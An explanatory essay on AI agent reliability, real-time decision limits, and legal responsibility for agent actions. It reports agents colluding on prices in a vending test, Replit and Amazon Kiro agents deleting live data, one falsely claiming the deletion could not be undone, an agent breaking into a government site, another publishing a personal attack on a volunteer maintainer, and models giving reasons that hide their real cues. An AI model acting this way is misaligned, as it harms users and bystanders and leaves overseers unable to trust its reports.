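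Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's departure from the goal it was trained on and that goal's departure from what the developers wanted. Better training reduces the first part and the variance, so the second part can come to dominate, though they believe their own tasks had little of it. Instructions can cause the same mismatch between goal and intent. In the vending competition, where only money counted, Claude Opus 5 joined price agreements in every run, so repeating the test would only have produced more of them.

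### Getting it right every time

An owner who leaves refunds to an agent needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. A measure called pass^k captures this. It comes from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in shops and airlines, and systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* defines it as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at a task. If the agent's chance of completing task $i$ is $p_i$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

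$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, called pass^8, is only $0.9^8$, or 43%. If it instead always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the other 10%, its pass^8 is 90%. Both agents would average 90% on an ordinary test. Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works, which for the first agent is almost 100% with eight attempts. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try eight versions and keep the one that runs, but less useful to a customer, who gets only one decision.

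For tasks that an agent simply passes or fails, pass^k and error-incoherence are closely related. The squared bias on a task is $(1-p_i)^2$ and the variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2}{1-\text{pass}^1}$$

This gives 90% for the first agent and 0% for the second. Subtracting each result from 1 gives the chance that an agent would fail again on a task it has just failed, which is 10% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

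### How reliable are current agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each model five times on every task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. They scored consistency on each task as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

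Accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, but overall reliability, which also covers qualities such as robustness to rewording, improved only slightly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Many also did worse when researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

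The tracker's figures also give a rough estimate of how often failures recur. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, with a consistency score of 0.85. Corrected for the small number of runs, its error-incoherence is about 23%, so it would fail again on about 77% of the tasks it had just failed. Across the 15 agents, this repeat-failure rate ranges from just under 70% to over 90%.

This finding may not contradict the picture of models as a hot mess, because the two studies count errors differently. On a pass-or-fail test, an agent that fails in five different ways counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the settings allowed it. Their results suggest that an owner could learn from repeated trials which jobs not to give an agent, but not exactly what it would do wrong.

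Scattered errors would be easier to manage if agents could identify when they were likely to be wrong. Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not reliably better at identifying which attempts succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the most accurate agent scored 0.54 for this, and the best score of any agent was 0.75. If the most accurate agent referred its doubtful cases to a person, its selection would be little better than random.

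Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs attention separate from accuracy, because models are still far from perfect on realistic work and two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. A model that was always right would not need this separate attention, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

Toloka's 2026 *Agents don’t have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine business tasks in seven fields. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass^5, the rate of succeeding on all five attempts at a task, at 52%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 33%. Without the success rate for single attempts, it isn't clear how scattered the failures were. For GPT-5.5, that rate could be anywhere from 52%, if it always passed or always failed each task, to 88%, if it was equally likely to fail every task. Toloka is a vendor reporting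 its own data, and GPT-5.5 has since had successors.

On longer tasks, a more capable model can fail more dramatically. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that frontier models had the highest rate of "meltdowns", up to 19%, because they attempted ambitious plans that they sometimes lost control of. Adding memory software made all ten models worse at long tasks. In the puzzle games, by contrast, better memory greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score, so the benefit probably depends on what the software stores and how well the model uses it.

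### Are people more consistent?

People's errors are also a mixture of consistent and scattered ones. On the BLiMP grammar test, pooling people's answers removed about 60% of their errors, which suggests that more than half were individual slips. The researchers who ranked Sohl-Dickstein's list disagreed far more about coherence, although they all worked in related fields. If an owner replaced her agent with three part-time managers, they would presumably issue some inconsistent refunds too.

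A person's consistency is harder to measure, because someone who sees the same question twice may remember her first answer. A fair test would give shop managers a set of refund requests, then mix the same requests into a larger batch a few weeks later. Researchers could then compare the changes in the managers' decisions with the differences between separate runs of the agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested only AI agents, and the people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked the list only once.

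A second opinion from a model may also be less useful than one from a person. Asking the same model again reduces scatter but not bias. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Two managers with different experience are less likely to share a mistaken belief about the refund policy, unless the same person trained them both.

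## Can a model act in a world that keeps moving while it thinks?

The best language models still do very poorly when the world keeps moving while they think. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of a set of short computer games when each game paused until the model chose a move, but only 9% when the games kept running. Slow answers cause most of that drop, so a slow model does better if a program or a faster model can make the quick decisions for it. Language models are also often wrong about where things are and don't check, which is a further problem when they control robots.

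### Why a late correction can make things worse

Someone adjusting a shower feels the water, decides it is too cold, turns the tap and feels the water again. Engineers call this feedback control. If warm water takes ten seconds to arrive, she keeps turning the tap, scalds herself and then turns it back too far, because she is always reacting to the tap's setting from ten seconds earlier.

The simplest equation for this is

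$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-T)$$

where $x$ is the distance from the target, $k$ is how strongly the controller corrects and $T$ is the delay. Without a delay, the error shrinks smoothly for any value of $k$, so a stronger correction is always faster. With a delay, there is a limit. To find it, suppose the error swings back and forth forever at the same size, as $x = \cos \omega t$. The left side is then $-\omega \sin \omega t$ and the right side is $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega T)$. These are equal if $\omega T = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$, so the swings keep their size when $kT = \pi/2$. If $kT$ is smaller they die away, and if it is larger they grow.

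A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to something she sees. A model that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens a second answers after 20 seconds, so it has to correct errors 100 times more gently. The person's correction rate $k$ can be almost 8 per second, while the model's must stay below 0.08. Even without the delay, a correction that gentle would need about 13 seconds to remove 63% of an error. Avoiding any overshoot requires $kT$, the correction rate times the delay, to be at most $1/e$, or about 0.37, which raises the 13 seconds to 54.

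How much a 20-second delay matters depends on how fast things change. Suppose a shop has 40 candles left and 300 people each order one. If the orders are spread over an hour, an agent that reacts 20 seconds late to the candles selling out accepts about two orders too many. If they all arrive within a minute, it accepts 100 too many.

The limit applies to a controller that responds only to its latest observation. A controller that can predict where things will be when its action takes effect can aim for that point, as a person does when she catches a ball. But the prediction has to cover the whole delay. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) uses a robot test in which the target moves at 6 centimetres a second while the robot's model computes. The target would travel about a centimetre in a person's reaction time and more than a metre in 20 seconds.

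*System1-Arena* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for web browsing, text games, customer support and coding pause while the model decides. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, which Astra learned so efficiently, also do not advance until the player moves. High scores on such tests show that a model can choose good moves, but not whether it can choose them in time.

### A fast model, a slow model, or both?

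In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the model computes. In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner whose plans can change. If the model hasn't answered by the next step, the game makes a default move, so the snake keeps going straight and the cook stands still.

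To keep the results independent of hardware, the researchers measured time in tokens. Each step of a game lasted as long as a model needs to write a set number of tokens, from 4,000 at the highest time pressure to 32,000 at the lowest. Separately from the time pressure, they made the games harder with longer crossings, more obstacles and a longer kitchen counter.

The fast agent used DeepSeek V3, which answered at every step without long reasoning. The slow agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then produced a series of moves. These are the average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result in any run:

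| Tokens per step | Fast agent | Slow agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow agent failed because it planned from an old position. In one game it correctly saw that the nearest apple was a trap, but the snake had moved while the agent reasoned, so following the plan steered the snake into a wall. The fast agent knew where the snake was but went for the apple. The fast agent's average fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones.

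AgileThinker, the researchers' own design, runs both models at once. The slow model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the fast model uses the current state of the game and whatever the slow model has written so far to choose a move. That reasoning may be several steps out of date, but a warning about a trap often still applies. In the hard games, AgileThinker scored 0.50. It worked best when the fast model had just enough time to finish its answer, which was about 5,000 of 8,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

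Cutting the slow model off when time ran out didn't work. It scored about 0.01 on average, because it usually hadn't decided yet. Telling a model its limit in advance isn't reliable either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote more than its limit allowed.

These games are only loosely real-time. At DeepSeek's speed of about 21 tokens a second, 8,000 tokens take six minutes, so the snake moves ten times an hour. When the researchers ran the games by the clock at that pace, AgileThinker averaged 0.74, the fast agent 0.39 and the slow agent 0.05. The experiment is good evidence for dividing the work between two models, but it doesn't show that either model could play Snake at its normal speed.

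AgileThinker also has to read the slow model's unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't make available. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers could pass on only the finished answer. With this restriction, the combination beat the single agents on Freeway only in the two settings with the shortest steps.

### The same games, paused and running

Newer tests run games at normal speed and compare each model's performance with how it does when the game is paused. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write 100 small games for such a test. In one, the player enters a code on an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating. The model being tested sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. The researchers could run each game live, slow it down or freeze it until the model acted.

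Astra passed 9% of the hardest versions of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. It passed 75% when the games were paused. More reasoning helped only when Astra had time for it. With little reasoning, it passed 8% at normal speed, almost the same as with a lot, but only 58% when the games were paused.

One of the authors, who hadn't seen the games before, passed nine of 20 live games, averaging 2.2 minutes each. With so few games, the author's true success rate could be from about 23% to 68%, but even the lower figure is well above Astra's.

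Models can struggle in live games even when they don't have to interpret the graphics. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of each game and a list of legal moves. They tested six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, that kept running while the models chose a move. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to answer and averaged 1.5 out of 100. Jev, a decision model that scores a fixed list of options instead of writing text, answered in half a second and averaged 13.5. When the games were paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six.

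Even a delay of less than a second can make a safe move fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so by the time it turned, the move led to a deadly square. Answering quickly isn't enough, though. One small decision model answered faster than Jev but averaged only 4.4, and no model in the main comparison averaged more than 16.6.

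*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and agents on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction. People succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, and the best agent, Astra, in 32%. On the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7% of attempts and Astra in 52%. Weighted by the number of tasks, Astra did better overall, at 44% against about 33% for people.

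The web result overstates how well Astra compares with people. The 27 participants came from an online recruitment site and had to learn unfamiliar rules while being timed. A person who had run such auctions for a month would presumably do much better. The agents also received a list of everything they could click, in addition to the screenshot. The result does show that reading speed matters as much as reaction speed when a task begins with a page of instructions.

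When several agents play together, one agent's delay can help another. In the multiplayer shooting game in *ROAR* (2026), every model's average score fell when the game ran in real time, and it fell most when the agents had to cooperate. But in the levels with opponents, two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, kept or slightly improved their scores, perhaps because the delay hurt their opponents more.

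### Deadlines in minutes

An office assistant has to act on time, even if it rarely needs fast reflexes. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages, calendars and taxis. The simulated clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to ask the colleagues the user is meeting who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

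GPT-5 did worse on these timed tasks the more it reasoned. It scored 5.2% with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with a little and 0% with a lot. On tasks that only required a long series of correct actions, more reasoning raised its score from 31.9% to 69.2%. When the researchers made its answers take no simulated time, its score on the timed tasks with the most reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%. Some of the remaining failures were due to the basic software, which couldn't perform two actions at almost the same moment, as some of the tasks require.

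The highest score for timed tasks on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All its entries date from September 2025, so it provides no evidence about current models. *Words to World* (2026) tests agents in physical environments, and fifteen of its tasks have timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on ten of those tasks, and Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on eight. The agents have to schedule actions, keep track of what is pending and check that each action worked, which is closer to running a shop than playing Snake is.

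Here are the success rates from the tests that ran the same tasks with and without the model's delay:

| Source | Model | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Froger and colleagues, timed tasks | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 34% | 0% |
| Froger and colleagues, timed tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 8% |

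### Handing over the quick decisions

An owner who worries about selling candles she doesn't have needs a line of code that takes the listing down when the stock reaches zero, not a faster agent. A model can write that code in advance, so it doesn't have to react when the candles sell out.

Astra did this when Aggarwal and Welleck let it run programs. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, about as fast as a person reacts. For a safe with moving gears, its script made up for the delay by estimating how the gears were turning and predicting when to make each release. Astra's success rate in live games rose from 9% to 31%. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, rose only from 1% to 5%.

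The method works only if the model can determine beforehand what the code should do. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 wrote good programs for Freeway, where a program can search through the possible crossings. With enough time, these programs scored about 0.95. Its Snake programs never averaged more than 0.24. One of them searched only five moves ahead, so it couldn't detect traps beyond that.

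Pan and colleagues instead used a slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, as a coach between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. The researchers kept new instructions only if they improved Jev's scores on separate practice tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the slow model during play. The instructions also raised the average scores of three other models, although some did worse in particular games. This resembles how people practise, since a driver who doesn't reason about the clutch in traffic may well think about it afterwards.

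*AutoPILOT* (2026) lists other agents that pair a slow model with simple reflex rules, a prepared set of large moves, or options held back until a timer runs out. In most of them, the fast part is either another model, which has its own delay, or code that a programmer wrote for one particular game.

### Why talking to a model can feel slow

Conversation allows very little delay. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages and found that people typically begin to answer about 0.2 seconds after the other speaker stops. Preparing even a single word takes about 0.6 seconds, so listeners must start planning their reply and predict when their turn will come while the other person is still talking.

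A voice assistant that takes turns waits for a silence long enough to suggest that the user has finished, converts the speech to text, has a language model write a reply and converts the reply back to speech. Each stage adds to the delay. Shortening the wait for silence doesn't help much, because the assistant then interrupts users who pause to think. OpenAI said in 2024 that its earlier voice mode, which chained separate models in this way, had average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. It reported an average of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, which processed sound directly.

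Some models listen while they speak. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams and produces either speech or silence for every 0.08-second slice. It never has to decide that the user's turn is over, so the user can interrupt or say "mm-hm" without halting the conversation. Kyutai's own figure for the delay in practice is about 0.2 seconds, which matches the gap between human speakers, but a slow internet connection would add to it.

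A model that answers this quickly has hardly any time to reason. At 100 tokens a second, it can generate only 20 tokens in 0.2 seconds. The agent can immediately tell a customer the shop's opening hours, but if the customer disputes a refund, it needs to look up the order and think about the policy. It then has to pause or talk while a slower model works, as people do when they say "let me check".

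Models that can speak quickly don't yet act well in fast-moving settings. Tang and colleagues tested three models built for live interaction (GPT-Realtime-2 and two versions of Gemini Live), and none did better than Astra's 44%. They note that earlier tests of such models mainly covered conversation and describing a video as it plays, where a slightly late answer doesn't change what happens next.

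### Robots that work at two speeds

A robot holding a slipping cup has to tighten its grip within a fraction of a second. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind deal with this. A language model interprets the request and plans the steps. A separate, faster network, called a motor policy, turns camera images and a short instruction into joint movements. Figure uses a language model with only 7 billion weights, partly to keep the delay short.

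When Figure introduced this system, Helix, in February 2025, it said that the language model updated its output seven to nine times a second and the motor policy sent commands 200 times a second. The motor policy can then handle errors that grow quickly, such as dropping the cup, and the language model can handle slower ones, such as putting it in the wrong cupboard.

Even a motor policy may take longer to compute a move than the robot takes to make it. Many policies therefore use action chunking, in which the network outputs a series of moves at once. A chunk of 50 moves, at 50 moves a second, keeps the arm busy for one second while the network computes the next chunk. If each chunk lasts $H$ seconds and takes $T$ seconds to compute, its last move relies on an image that is $T + H$ seconds old. Longer chunks make movement smoother and allow a slower network, but the robot takes longer to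 respond if someone moves the object it is reaching for.

The robot can also run through a planned series of moves faster than the network specified. *Same Path, Less Time* tried this in simulation with two motor policies. The success rate of one of them, π0.5, fell from 96.8% to 95.0%, but it completed 28% more tasks in the same time. The gain has a limit, since doubling the speed in an earlier trial cut its success rate from 97% to 89%.

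Motor policies learn mostly from demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. The amount of demonstration needed depends heavily on how much the robot has to learn. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues, who popularised action chunking, used about ten minutes of demonstrations to train a pair of robot arms on tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. Figure used about 500 hours for Helix, which has to pick up a wide range of household objects. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation.

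A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while GEN-0 and Helix had up to tens of thousands of times as much practice. As with learning to drive, counting the person's earlier experience reduces the gap. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours. GEN-0 had a little over three times that much practice, and Helix had less than 1% as much, though Helix started from a model already trained on text and images. Neither robot can do nearly as much with its hands as a teenager can, so the comparison still favours people, but nobody has measured by how much.

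### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench tests the language model without the motor policy. Andon Labs, which also built the simulated vending machines, gave models control of a small wheeled robot in an office and asked them to deliver butter. The robot has no arms, and the model chooses simple actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks, which were five separate parts of the job and one complete delivery. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

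People completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. All three models have had successors since the test came out in October 2025, so these scores may not reflect the current gap.

Slowness doesn't explain the result. When models succeeded, they finished faster than people on every task, although the controls suited models better. The models often failed to look again after acting. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had left the place marked on the map. Every person operating the robot noticed and asked where to go, but no model did. In another, the robot had to wait for someone to confirm taking the butter. Grok 4 announced the delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Models succeeded in 10% of attempts at this task, and people in 67%. Models also ruined many of the simulated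 vending machine runs by making assumptions about deliveries without checking them.

The other common problem was a poor sense of space. One task limited each trip to four metres, so the models had to plan a route in stages. They repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the target, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60% of attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed moves had made the robot drift round a corner. In another run, the same model turned right to see a bag better, turned back too far and concluded that it was lost.

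The robot also drove down stairs. When told it was on wheels, the model avoided them, but it often mistook stairs for a ramp or went too close while trying to photograph them. In its account of the project, Andon Labs says the robot could solve maths questions that nobody on the team could, yet kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office.

### What would remove each limit?

Faster computing would remove much of the problem in games. Slowing a game by a factor of 16 helps Astra about as much as making the model 16 times faster, and it raised Astra's success rate to 48%, about the same as that of the one person who tried the games. Similar gains could come from better chips, smaller models or shorter answers. Tang and colleagues' experiment suggests that shorter answers matter a great deal. When they replaced the real delay with one second for every 64 tokens, which removes waiting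 time on the company's servers, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 14% to 30%. That is still 40 points below its score with the game paused, and most of the remaining loss comes from how much the model writes before it acts.

Other limits seem to come from training on text that doesn't change while the model reads it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model sees tokens but has no direct sense of elapsed time, and that the time an answer takes also depends on hardware and network traffic, which don't appear in the prompt. This may be why GPT-5 kept reasoning past its deadlines. Models also have trouble following change. Even with the games running at 1/64 of normal speed, Astra scored 18 points lower than it did with them paused.

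The obvious remedy is to train models in settings that keep changing while they think. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes doing this with a game that continues while the model reasons. The software inserts each new state of the game into the reasoning as it appears, to keep the model from reasoning about a situation that no longer exists, as the slow agent did in Snake. The time pressure rises gradually during training, and a model trained this way could learn when further thought isn't worth the delay.

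It isn't clear that faster chips or practice against the clock would fix a poor sense of space. Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about the physical world, but it scored 27% on Butter-Bench, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. ER 1.5 may be a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is useless. Ordinary navigation software can help by planning routes around walls, as it has for decades, but it can't detect that the person the robot is looking for has gone to lunch. To do that, the model has to compare what the camera shows with what it expected to see. Developers could train it to do so by rewarding only deliveries that someone received.

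## Who answers for a decision that a model makes?

The law holds a person or a company responsible for a model's decision. Courts and legislatures have so far refused to let defendants blame the model. This rule works well when a customer knows who caused a loss and can prove it, but it did little for the victims of two incidents in 2026. In one, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and the agent's owner stayed anonymous. In the other, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out almost three months later, when OpenAI told it.

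### Reasons, penalties, payment and correction

An employee who wrongly refuses a refund can explain the decision, take a penalty, help pay for the damage and act differently next time. A model will also give reasons, but they may not be what caused the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when A was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

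Those models are now old, and people do the same thing. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. An employer can at least question an employee who knows that lying could get them fired, but for an agent, a record of its actions is better evidence than anything it writes afterwards. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database with records of over 1,200 executives, then wrongly told the user that he couldn't restore it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) recommend that the software log each action as it happens, which shows what the agent did, though not necessarily why.

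A model has no money, licence or reputation that a penalty could take away. Its developer can run thousands of copies from the same weights, so shutting down the copy that refused the refund leaves the others unchanged. A warning in the input that mistakes will lead to shutdown might still change what a model does. But carrying out the threat has no further effect on the other copies unless someone puts it into the input or the training data.

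Compensation has to come from someone else too, since even an agent with a credit card, like Luna, spends its operator's money.

Mistakes can be easier to correct in software than in people. A developer who finds a fault can fix every copy at once, while a dismissed employee's successor may make the same mistake again. But a model's weights stay fixed in use, so someone has to notice the error, change the instructions, the software or the weights, and check that the change worked. Penalties are therefore useful when they fall on the people who can correct the model.

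### Is anybody to blame?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap", meaning that sometimes nobody could justly be blamed for what a machine did. We normally hold people responsible for an act only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves, so if it does harm, either the maker made a mistake or the user ignored the instructions. A learning machine gets its behaviour from experience, and its maker may be unable to predict or even read what it has learned. If neither the maker nor the user could have foreseen or prevented a particular act, Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them.

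The usual reply is that people chose everything that made the act possible. Medsker and Virmani make this argument about AI agents in the newsletter of ACM SIGAI, a professional society for AI researchers. Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it works without instructions at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a being that can choose its own moral rules and so bear responsibility. Medsker and Virmani call it a category mistake to confuse the two meanings, as a company does when it blames a failure on "autonomous behavior". They argue that for every such failure, somebody designed the training, set the permissions and approved the deployment.

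This answers much of Matthias's argument but not all of it. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for taking the risk. Likewise, a firm that gives an agent the ability to delete its main database is to blame if the agent does so, even if the firm couldn't foresee the agent's exact reason. The remaining gap is harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame for that harm, but somebody still has to bear the loss, and the law can decide who without finding anyone at fault.

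Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had helped create the conditions for those mistakes.

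Medsker and Virmani see another crumple zone in an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a cost-tracking service, but it deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China had no service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than was appropriate. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure, since it was over before anyone could intervene, but narrower permissions would have prevented it, as their own recommendations imply. Their better point is that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but not when agents did. The company was at fault for that omission, not the engineer.

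They also warn that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions may protect the company more than its customers. To review an action properly, a person needs to know why the agent proposes it, what data it used and whether the action is reversible. She also needs enough time to think, and the software has to block the action if she rejects it. A review that meets these conditions may still not be worthwhile, but if they aren't met, the reviewer can do little except take the blame.

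### Who pays under the law?

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada shows that a tribunal can hold a company accountable for its chatbot's mistakes even when the company denies responsibility for them. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it still refused the refund. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to about C$812.

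The ruling has limited weight elsewhere. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. Medsker and Virmani add that it depended on conditions that rarely occur together, including a single clear loss, an obvious cause and a tribunal able to hear the case.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops defendants from blaming the AI, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Under the California Civil Code, the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable or point to someone else's fault. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. A company could win by showing that no careful company would have expected what its agent did, which would leave much the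 same gap that Matthias described.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* connects the law to a 1979 IBM training slide, which stated that a computer can't be accountable and therefore must never make a management decision. California agrees that computers can't be accountable but doesn't forbid them from making such decisions. Since they already do, the responsibility goes to whoever built, modified or used them.

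The European Union goes further for injuries and damaged property. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any ability the product had to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later update it controlled. It may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

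The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not business data or property used only for business. If an agent that controls a home's heating lets the pipes freeze and burst, the owner can claim for the ruined floor. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone whose agent books the wrong flight has to rely on contract law or national negligence rules.

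A companion proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani see this as part of a wider regulatory retreat. The revised Product Liability Directive also helps claimants with evidence, but only for the kinds of damage it covers, so the withdrawal matters most to people who lose money or suffer discrimination because of an AI system.

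Proof is difficult in every country because the company usually holds the logs. Running the model again may not help, since its errors can vary between attempts. Under the EU directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

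Foreseeability should become a weaker defence over time. Every published incident makes the next one of the same kind harder to call a surprise.

Dividing a loss among several parties is also hard. One company may train the model, another may write the scaffolding, and someone else may run the agent. The EU directive makes all the liable companies responsible for the whole loss, so the victim can collect all of it from any one of them. In California, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays only its own share of non-financial harm, such as distress. If a court there values someone's distress at $100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on an operator nobody can find, the victim gets at most $30,000 for it.

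### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project required that a human understand each contribution, and it had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy.

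Several days later, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents. It had its own accounts and used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had supervised it very little, and denied asking for the attack or reading it before publication.

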